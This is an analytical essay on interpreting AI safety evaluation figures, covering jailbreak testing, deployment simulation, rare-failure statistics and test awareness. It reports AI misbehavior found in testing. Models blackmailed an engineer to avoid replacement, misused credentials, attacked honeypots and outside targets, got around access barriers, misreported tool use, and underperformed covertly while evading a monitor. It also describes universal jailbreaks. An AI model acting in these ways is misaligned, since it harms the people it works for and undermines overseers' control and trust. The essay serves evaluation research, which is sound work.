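Universal jailbreaks also matter more because serious misuse usually takes many steps. If an attacker needs 20 answers and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, getting all 20 takes about 2,000 attempts on average, which gives the company many chances to notice and ban the account. With a reliable universal jailbreak, the attacker needs only about 20 attempts. For biological threats, OpenAI says it is less concerned about one response slipping past one layer of defense, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help.

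AISI's finding is a lower bound on danger for the version it tested, since it shows that experts with that access could defeat the safeguards in six hours. It is less conclusive about the version OpenAI released, because OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. That test used a fixed set of known attacks, so it doesn't show whether another six hours of work would have produced a new one.

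The next model, GPT-5.6, had similar trouble. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. But according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the system card says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, also reports that AISI found such jailbreaks. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks it received. An automated search, even with a huge computing budget, is therefore not a worst-case test if human experts can still find jailbreaks it missed.

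Safeguards seem to be getting harder to beat. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months, although testers had succeeded against every system they tried. Four private testing organizations found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though OpenAI told them which safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and it then added protections against them. The evidence supports the claim that Astra is harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but not that it has no universal jailbreak. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind.

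### How large a budget to assume

Testers with enough time, computing power and inside knowledge may break almost any safeguard, and their success then reveals little about the risk from real attackers. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI warns that testers can miss a serious attack if their budget is too small, and overstate how likely or severe the problem is if it is too large. It recommends testing the strongest credible attack within a defined budget. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded the resources an attack would require, because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken at all.

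Real attackers face obstacles that many tests leave out. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, so 150 attempts from one account may not be realistic. OpenAI's internal testers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow. Ordinary users can't see either, so attacks are harder for them to find.

For prompt injection, as for hacking, the number of attempts to assume depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker targeting one company may get only a few. Someone who plants an instruction on a popular website gets one attempt at each visiting agent, but thousands may visit. If 0.5% of 10,000 agents follow the instruction, the attacker has 50 victims. The average success rate per attempt is the right figure for estimating that harm, but it understates the risk to a single target attacked repeatedly.

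The objection about budgets applies most strongly to results that need thousands of attempts or access that outsiders can't get. It applies much less to the GPT-5.5 finding, because a criminal group or a hostile state could easily obtain six hours of expert work.

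## Reading misbehavior rates from hard tests and from ordinary use

A model can have two published rates for the same misbehavior that differ by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example for harassment, which covers abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person or group. On a set of difficult conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, so 17.8% of its responses broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break them in conversations meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT use. The first rate is roughly 320 times the second.

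### Two rates for harassment

As with Astra, OpenAI built the hard test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and ordinary traffic contains few of those. Suppose one turn in 318 is as hard as the test and the model never fails on the rest. A 17.8% failure rate on the hard turns would then be a 0.056% failure rate across all turns. Real conversations don't divide cleanly into hard and easy, but the example shows that the two rates are compatible.

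The two rates also use different units. The hard-test rate is a share of selected test cases, while the ordinary-use estimate is a share of all the model's turns. Neither is the share of conversations that contain harassment. If every conversation had 20 model turns, that share would be between 0.056%, if every turn in an affected conversation broke the rules, and 1.1%, if no conversation had more than one turn that did.

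A company planning how many reviewers to hire needs the rate from ordinary use. At 0.056%, a billion turns would include about 560,000 violations, whereas the hard test's 17.8% would suggest 178 million. The hard test is better for seeing whether a model has improved on the cases that used to go wrong. On the harassment test, GPT-5.1 failed 29.4% of cases and GPT-5.5 failed 17.8%, so GPT-5.5 is clearly better at handling them.

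OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower than 0.056%, because the estimate covers the model alone and ChatGPT has other protections that can stop a harmful reply. False alarms by the automatic grader could also make either rate too high. On the hate category of the hard test, GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than GPT-5.4, scoring 0.868 to GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI traced the difference to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

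### How deployment simulation works

The 0.056% comes from a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's version of it:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just after a user's message.
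2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. An AI grader labels each reply for every kind of misbehavior on OpenAI's list. The share it labels becomes the forecast for ordinary use, so 56 labelled replies in 100,000 would give a forecast of 0.056%.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies by the new model, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

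Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts once after the model's launch, but fixed them before looking at any post-release data. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. That is accurate enough for most planning, but some forecasts were much worse. In what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the rate after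 release was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The method is most useful when behavior changes a lot from one model to the next. For example, the rate at which models misreported what their tools had done rose from 65 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had predicted 198. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate than a simple guess that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. Across all 20 kinds, however, it was no more accurate on average than that guess.

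#### A forecast that was too low three times

The forecasts for harassment had a consistent bias. The table gives them alongside the rates that Williams and colleagues measured after release.

| Model | Failure rate on hard prompts | Forecast per 100,000 turns | Measured per 100,000 turns | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.4% | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
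| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |

If the 0.056% estimate for GPT-5.5 was too low by a similar factor, the true rate would be about 0.10%. OpenAI's expectation that the real rate would be lower therefore deserves some caution. ChatGPT's extra protections reduce the rate, but the method's past errors on harassment suggest that the starting figure was too low. OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5.5 card that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The 0.056% is best read as a typical-case estimate that could be too high or too low, but is probably within a factor of two or three of the true rate. Even 0.10% would be far below 17.8%.

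Williams and colleagues think most of the large errors arose because they generated the test replies with different software from what the live product uses. They say OpenAI has since fixed this problem, so later forecasts may not share the bias on harassment. If the simulated environment had matched the product perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Other limits are harder to remove. The sample leaves out business accounts, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would respond to it. People may also start using a more capable model for different things. Within a single release, the rates of many misbehaviors varied more from week to week than they did between models.

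The check after release doesn't test the grader, because the same grader labels both the forecast and the real traffic. If it missed half of all harassment in both, the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was twice as high as forecast. The method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

#### No fixed conversion from hard tests to ordinary use

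With only a hard-test score to go on, it is tempting to divide by 320 and treat the result as an ordinary rate. For harassment this would have worked tolerably well, since the hard-test failure rate was between 330 and 420 times the measured rate for all three models in the table. For sexual content it would have failed badly. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the hard prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns. The ratio between the two dropped from about 125 to 44. (The simulation also wrongly predicted a fall.)

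Hard tests don't always predict the direction of change correctly either. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 and the simulation in 12. This count is a little strict, because three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. But GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the hard extremism prompts and still produced extremist content in about 5 of every 100,000 turns, so the failure rate on a hard test is normally, but not always, an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use.

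People outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT traffic, but they can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. An outside estimate like this is rough, but it is a better guide to ordinary use than a hard-test score read as a typical rate.

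### Astra's flags on internal coding tasks

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next turn for each, and used an AI monitor to rate any misbehavior from 0 to 4.

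Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received 34 flags of severity 3 or more (one per 1,600 tasks), and Sol received 73 (one per 740). Neither model received a flag of severity 4.

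The comparison between the models is more trustworthy than either rate, because both models had the same tasks, simulated tools and monitor. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But 53% fewer flags may still overstate the improvement. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

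The misbehavior rate also depends heavily on the severity cut-off. The monitor gave Astra a flag of severity 1 or 2, for things like exaggerating how well a task had gone, in 13.62% of tasks, more than 200 times the rate at severity 3 or above in the same simulation. Totals also don't show which kinds of misbehavior were flagged. Astra received fewer flags overall than Sol but more for searching for credentials, which a security team might care about more than the total.

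Astra's rate of one serious flag per 1,600 tasks comes from OpenAI's own use, so it is a weak guide to the rate an outside customer would see. OpenAI's engineers work on its own code and may give agents access to sensitive internal systems, which creates more chances for serious overreach. Customers may give vaguer instructions or have fewer controls, which could make overreach more common. The sample also covers only tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI could reconstruct. These differences could raise or lower a customer's rate, and nobody has measured them. A large customer could get a better estimate by replaying its own past tasks in an isolated environment.

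The finding that Astra behaved better than Sol is more likely to carry over to ordinary use, because Astra also behaved better on several deliberately difficult tests. In one, the model had to respect a barrier such as an access error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Like the 17.8% for harassment, the 19% is not a rate for ordinary work, because every run in the test began at a barrier.

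### How the blackmail experiments became a headline

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments show what can happen when the public hears about a result from an extreme test. In the original version, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. They had built the scenario so that its only real options were to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail.

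Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios, including this one. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In an even more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

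Anthropic did not present these as rates for ordinary use. Its researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They called the scenario with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". They concluded that similar behavior in models from different companies pointed to a general risk from AI agents rather than a quirk of one developer's training.

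#### What the news reports conveyed

Most people learned of the experiments through headlines. The first reports, in May 2025, covered only Claude Opus 4. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) fits the evidence well, because one convincing example is enough to show an ability. The headline of the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* is more misleading. It mentions the threat of removal but not the lack of any other way out, so it reads like a prediction about any threatened model. The article's opening sentence qualifies the claim with "sometimes". An early Fortune story (2025) did explain that the model had only two real options, and quoted Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 generally preferred ethical ways of protecting itself.

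Nolan's headline the following month used the highest rate. Its qualifiers, "up to" and "when their goals or existence is threatened", are accurate, and the article quotes Anthropic's caveats at length. But someone who reads only the headline sees the rate without its most important condition.

The 96% blackmail rate applies only when the scenario occurs. Estimating how often AI agents will blackmail people requires multiplying that rate by how often an agent faces replacement, holds damaging information about the person responsible and has no better option. If that happened in one deployment in a million, and the model behaved as it did in the test, the overall rate would be about one in a million. Nobody has measured how often this situation arises, so the experiments don't provide a typical rate.

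#### The critics' case

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the study irresponsible in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He argued that the researchers revised the prompt more than 200 times to get the result they wanted, that "blackmail was really the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen such behavior outside tests. He was responding to Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board and had said every model broke into systems it had no permission to use.

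The point about revisions is a good reason not to treat 96% as typical. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes a post in which Aengus Lynch, who co-wrote the study, had openly described "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Someone who tries hundreds of scenarios and reports the most successful one will get a high rate even from a model that rarely misbehaves. But Lynch added that the same prompts then worked on every other leading model. The search hadn't targeted those models, so it inflated their rates less than Claude's.

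Sacks's claim that the setup left no other logical result is too strong, since GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did not blackmail anyone in a fifth of their runs. The lack of real cases is some evidence that AI agents rarely blackmail people, but we would also expect it if the situation seldom arises. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a related real incident, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to pressure the maintainer into reversing the decision.

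*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends this kind of research because it aims to show that a behavior exists and what triggers it, not what a model usually does. I agree, as long as nobody reports the result as a typical rate. The essay also proposes measuring how long it takes people to get a model to misbehave. This would be more informative than a rate from the one scenario that worked best. A behavior that appears after ten minutes of trying is more worrying than one that takes a month, even if both final scenarios produce misbehavior 96% of the time.

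In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models sabotage research or help with fraud, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. They warn that a low rate for one model may only mean that they hadn't found the version of the scenario that makes it misbehave, and that 20 runs are too few to rank models. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 20 runs, for example, the 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 70%.

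Misreading test results also harms whoever publishes them. After the first wave of coverage, an essay in Fortune (2025) praised Anthropic for releasing a 120-page safety report and raised the possibility that the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. A developer that expects its worst test result to become a headline has a reason not to run the test, or not to publish the result.

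#### Why Anthropic later withheld the scores

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* left out the full results from an expanded version of these tests, which covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. This time the model had behaved almost perfectly. Anthropic withheld the scores because the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, so it might not behave as well in a real situation. The card does report a few bad results, which may have come from the model misunderstanding the scenario.

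Anthropic treats good and bad results differently, which is correct for a test of this kind. A high blackmail rate would have been a warning even in a contrived scenario, because it would show that the model blackmails under some conditions. A low rate provides little reassurance if the model recognizes the scenario as a test.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of up to 96%. The perfect scores don't by themselves show that the problem has gone away, because the post also explains that training a model on prompts very similar to the test lowers its blackmail rate without improving its behavior on a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after such training, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude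 Opus 4.5 and later models.

The same post reports a result that is much better evidence of real improvement than a perfect score on a test resembling the training. Anthropic trained an experimental model to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, which is quite unlike the blackmail scenario. The model's average misbehavior rate on three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 3%, and it also did better on the broader assessment.

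### The configuration behind the rate

Misbehavior rates depend on the instructions, tools and filters used with the model, so a rate for one configuration may not apply to another. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplace software, such as email and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to ask the user before acting. Users get the policy by default. The table shows the share of runs that ended in harm, such as leaked data or an unauthorized purchase.

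| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| Any harmful outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 5.6 |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 1.7 |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra's. Someone deciding whether to move from Sol to Astra should compare the rows with the policy, where Astra's advantage is about half as large. A developer who builds an agent without such a policy should use the other rows. OpenAI designed the tasks to be treacherous, so all these rates are probably higher than they would be in routine office work.

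Changing the instructions can affect misbehavior rates more than changing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges that appeared to give it internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The 12% rate is more relevant to a company whose instructions are often incomplete, and the 0.4% rate to one that spells out the limits every time.

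Anthropic found a similar effect for harmful requests when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in its coding tool, Claude Code. The model refused 69% of malicious requests without the extra instructions that Anthropic ships in the product, and 99% with them. A developer who uses the model without those instructions could see about 31% of such requests succeed, compared with less than 1% in the product.

#### Chatbots and voting questions

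Testers and developers can also disagree about which configuration a test covered. Suppose a nonprofit asks seven chatbots the same questions about how to vote, and 14% of all the answers are wrong or outdated, while the worst chatbot gets one in three wrong.

The chatbot's developer might object that some safeguards were inactive because the testers used the interface for developers instead of the website that voters would use. If so, the result would overstate the errors that voters see. The testers could check by asking the same questions on the website. If the results are comparable, one in three is a fair estimate of the error rate for voters who ask that chatbot similar questions. Either way, it would be a fair estimate for users of an app built on the interface for developers.

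A voter who uses one chatbot needs the error rate for that chatbot, and the 14% average across all seven is a poor guide to it. If the worst chatbot gets a third of its answers wrong, the other six must average about 11%.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Some rates are easy to misread because the denominator, the group that the percentage refers to, is narrower than the name suggests. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" based on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers were false. Artificial Analysis counts only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, and reports how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know:

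hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The share of all questions that received a wrong answer is the rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly. At a rate of 59%, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly gives wrong answers to 11.8% of all questions (59% of 20%), while one that answers 40% correctly gives wrong answers to 35.4% (59% of 60%).

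The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Dividing the wrong answers by the total of wrong and declined ones gives a hallucination rate of 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. If an improved version correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 30 wrong but declines only 10, so its rate rises to 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

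Small differences in this rate therefore don't show which model gives fewer false answers. If one model has a rate of 50% and answers 40% of the questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to 30% of them. A model with a rate of 59% that answers 50% correctly gives wrong answers to 29.5%. Large differences are more informative. A model with a rate of 4% can't have given wrong answers to more than 4% of the questions, however few it answered correctly. A model with a rate of 59% would have to answer more than 93% correctly to stay within that limit.

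The same improvement can also look large or small depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to include an error. Someone who checks every claim separately will notice the 23% improvement, but the 3% figure is the better measure for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

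In the workplace tests, Sol's 38.0% rate of unauthorized transactions is higher than its 18.8% rate of harmful outcomes of any kind. That would be impossible if both rates covered the same runs, so the 38.0% presumably covers only tasks in which the model could make a transaction. It is the better figure for an agent that handles payments, but it is far too high for one that can't spend money.

Averaging over a broad set of conversations can understate how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic had another AI model probe for many kinds of misbehavior in 830 simulated conversations, then averaged the scores for each kind over all of them, including conversations on unrelated topics. Suppose only 5% of the conversations gave the model an opportunity to deceive a user, and it did so in half of those. The average would be only 2.5%. Anthropic warns that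 the absolute scores are generally not informative for this reason, and that they are better for comparing models.

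## Reading zeros, very low rates and null results

A safety test with no failures doesn't show that the model never fails, though readers often take it that way. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 runs will usually complete 1,000 runs without a failure. Anyone relying on a zero therefore needs to know how high the true failure rate could be.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

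(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing this rule in 1983. By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

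The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower. It rises with the confidence level, to about 4.6/n at 99%. The exact two-sided interval that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes has an upper end of about 3.7/n at 95%, because half of the 5% allowance for error is assigned to the lower end. After a zero result, the lower end is always zero.

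In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received no flags of severity 4, the level for behavior that appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such flags at 3 ÷ 54,218, or about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI also reports a test by Apollo Research in which Astra produced no false data labels in 20,000 control runs, which gives an upper limit of about 1 in 6,700.

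A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the failure would be common in an unsafe model. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result cuts the odds by only 23%. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence against common failures but very little against rare catastrophic ones.

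### Missed failures and repeated scenarios

The rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a monitor catches only a share s of them, the limit on the true rate rises to 3 ÷ (n × s). For Astra's 54,218 tasks, that gives:

| Share of failures the monitor catches | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2.1% | 1 in 380 |

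The 2.1% is the share of cases that the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks and hide it. Without the instruction to hide, that layer still caught fewer than half. More blatant acts are much easier to catch, so 1 in 18,000 may be about right for them but far too low for covert underperformance. Outside synthetic tests, every severity 4 flag the monitor has raised was a false alarm, so nobody knows what share of real severity 4 cases it would catch.

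One remedy is to also count milder events, which happen often enough to measure. Astra's 34 flags of severity 3 or more correspond to a rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 1,100, with 95% confidence. This rate is more informative about Astra's ordinary behavior than the zero is, but it is a rate of flags, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

Repeating the same scenario weakens the limit in a different way. Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios 1,000 times each and sees no failures. If every run carried the same risk, the limit would be 1 in 6,700. But a model may fail reliably in some scenarios and never in others. The tester then has a sample of 20 scenarios, and the model could fail in as many as 14% of all such scenarios.

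Apollo's 20,000 control runs all came from one simulated research task. They give a tight upper limit on how often Astra falsifies labels in that task with those prompts. But they cover only one research task, and with n = 1 the exact formula gives a useless upper limit of 95%. OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks are much more varied, but they all came from its own staff.

### Small rates at deployment scale

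The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses. The zero in OpenAI's simulation can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 18,000, which would mean about 55 failures a day if customers gave Astra a million coding tasks a day.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Whether this matters depends on the harm, since a company can tolerate 55 rude replies a day but not one successful attack on a power grid. A tester would need 3 billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a billion uses would produce less than one failure on average.

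### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures without running billions of tests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that fails to draw out a harmful answer in one test might succeed once in ten tries, or once in a million. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the behavior being studied. For a specific harmful answer, the researchers can calculate that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

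The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that at the top of the range the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line.
3. Fit that line and extend it to the worst prompt expected among, say, 100,000.

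In an invented example, the worst 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behavior, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and this method assumes it will do so again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce the behavior about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test that took one response from each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no cases of the behavior.

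Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings in which they forecast the worst prompt, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method's errors therefore lean toward caution, but its forecasts are too low too often to serve as upper bounds.

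The forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their prompts when they see what works. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight that far.

A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), estimates elicitation probabilities from fewer samples. Its method alters a model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer to correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times as likely as it would be from the original, the original's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. On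 several small open models, the method matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

Their brute-force results also show how little we can learn from one response per prompt. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once, without any jailbreak. Some of that rise could be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Even so, 1.6% was clearly not an upper bound on the share of requests the model could answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

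The weighting method's estimate becomes unstable when the altered model seldom fails in some way that the original does, because the few examples of that failure get very large weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by sampling from the original model and devoting more of the budget to the most informative half-written responses.

### Astra and the honeypot

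ExploitGym is a set of hacking challenges in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on difficult ExploitGym problems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test to see whether its models would do something similar. It took the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, where the model was not supposed to look. Getting this flag was about as difficult as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems.

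At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's other published figures for Sol are 48% for going beyond the authorized target, in the launch announcement, and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the honeypot test later in September. Astra's figure was zero in all three cases.

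The difference between the models is real. A model that attacked as often as Sol would have only a 0.03% chance of completing even ten runs without an attack. Astra was capable of the attack, because it attacked successfully when OpenAI told it to. Undetected attacks are also unlikely, since a monitor that saw Astra's reasoning and actions caught all of those attacks.

It is much less clear why Astra left the honeypot alone. It may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to avoid the kinds of cheating that its training penalized. It may also have suspected a trap. OpenAI found that both models often reasoned about how the test worked. Astra mostly reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the honeypot itself. This is some evidence against the trap explanation, but Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning, so it may have left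 such a suspicion out. OpenAI says that tests in which models reason about the test itself "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals".

OpenAI warns that the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test covers only two planted services during unusually hard challenges. On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the card, it clarified that it had not built honeypot training environments to target this test or reproduce the Hugging Face incident, though it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks. It said it had built several of its other alignment tests after Astra's training was complete. It also stressed that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that its figures for reasoning about tests cover only what Astra writes down.

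OpenAI doesn't say why it made the additions, but the most likely reason is criticism after the launch. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, warned that a model trained against particular forms of cheating may just learn which ones its graders catch. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques developed long before the incident, and said that not explaining this in the card was "a miss".

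A sudden drop to zero could come from a model that reliably respects limits or from one that has spotted a trap and avoids it every time. The result alone can't distinguish the two, so some critics go too far when they consider it more worrying than a drop to, say, 15%. The way to find out is to test the model in a similar situation with a different setup, as AISI did.

### When the model suspects a test

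Evaluation awareness can make the measured misbehavior rate too low if the model behaves better than usual, or too high if it behaves less carefully because it treats the scenario as unreal.

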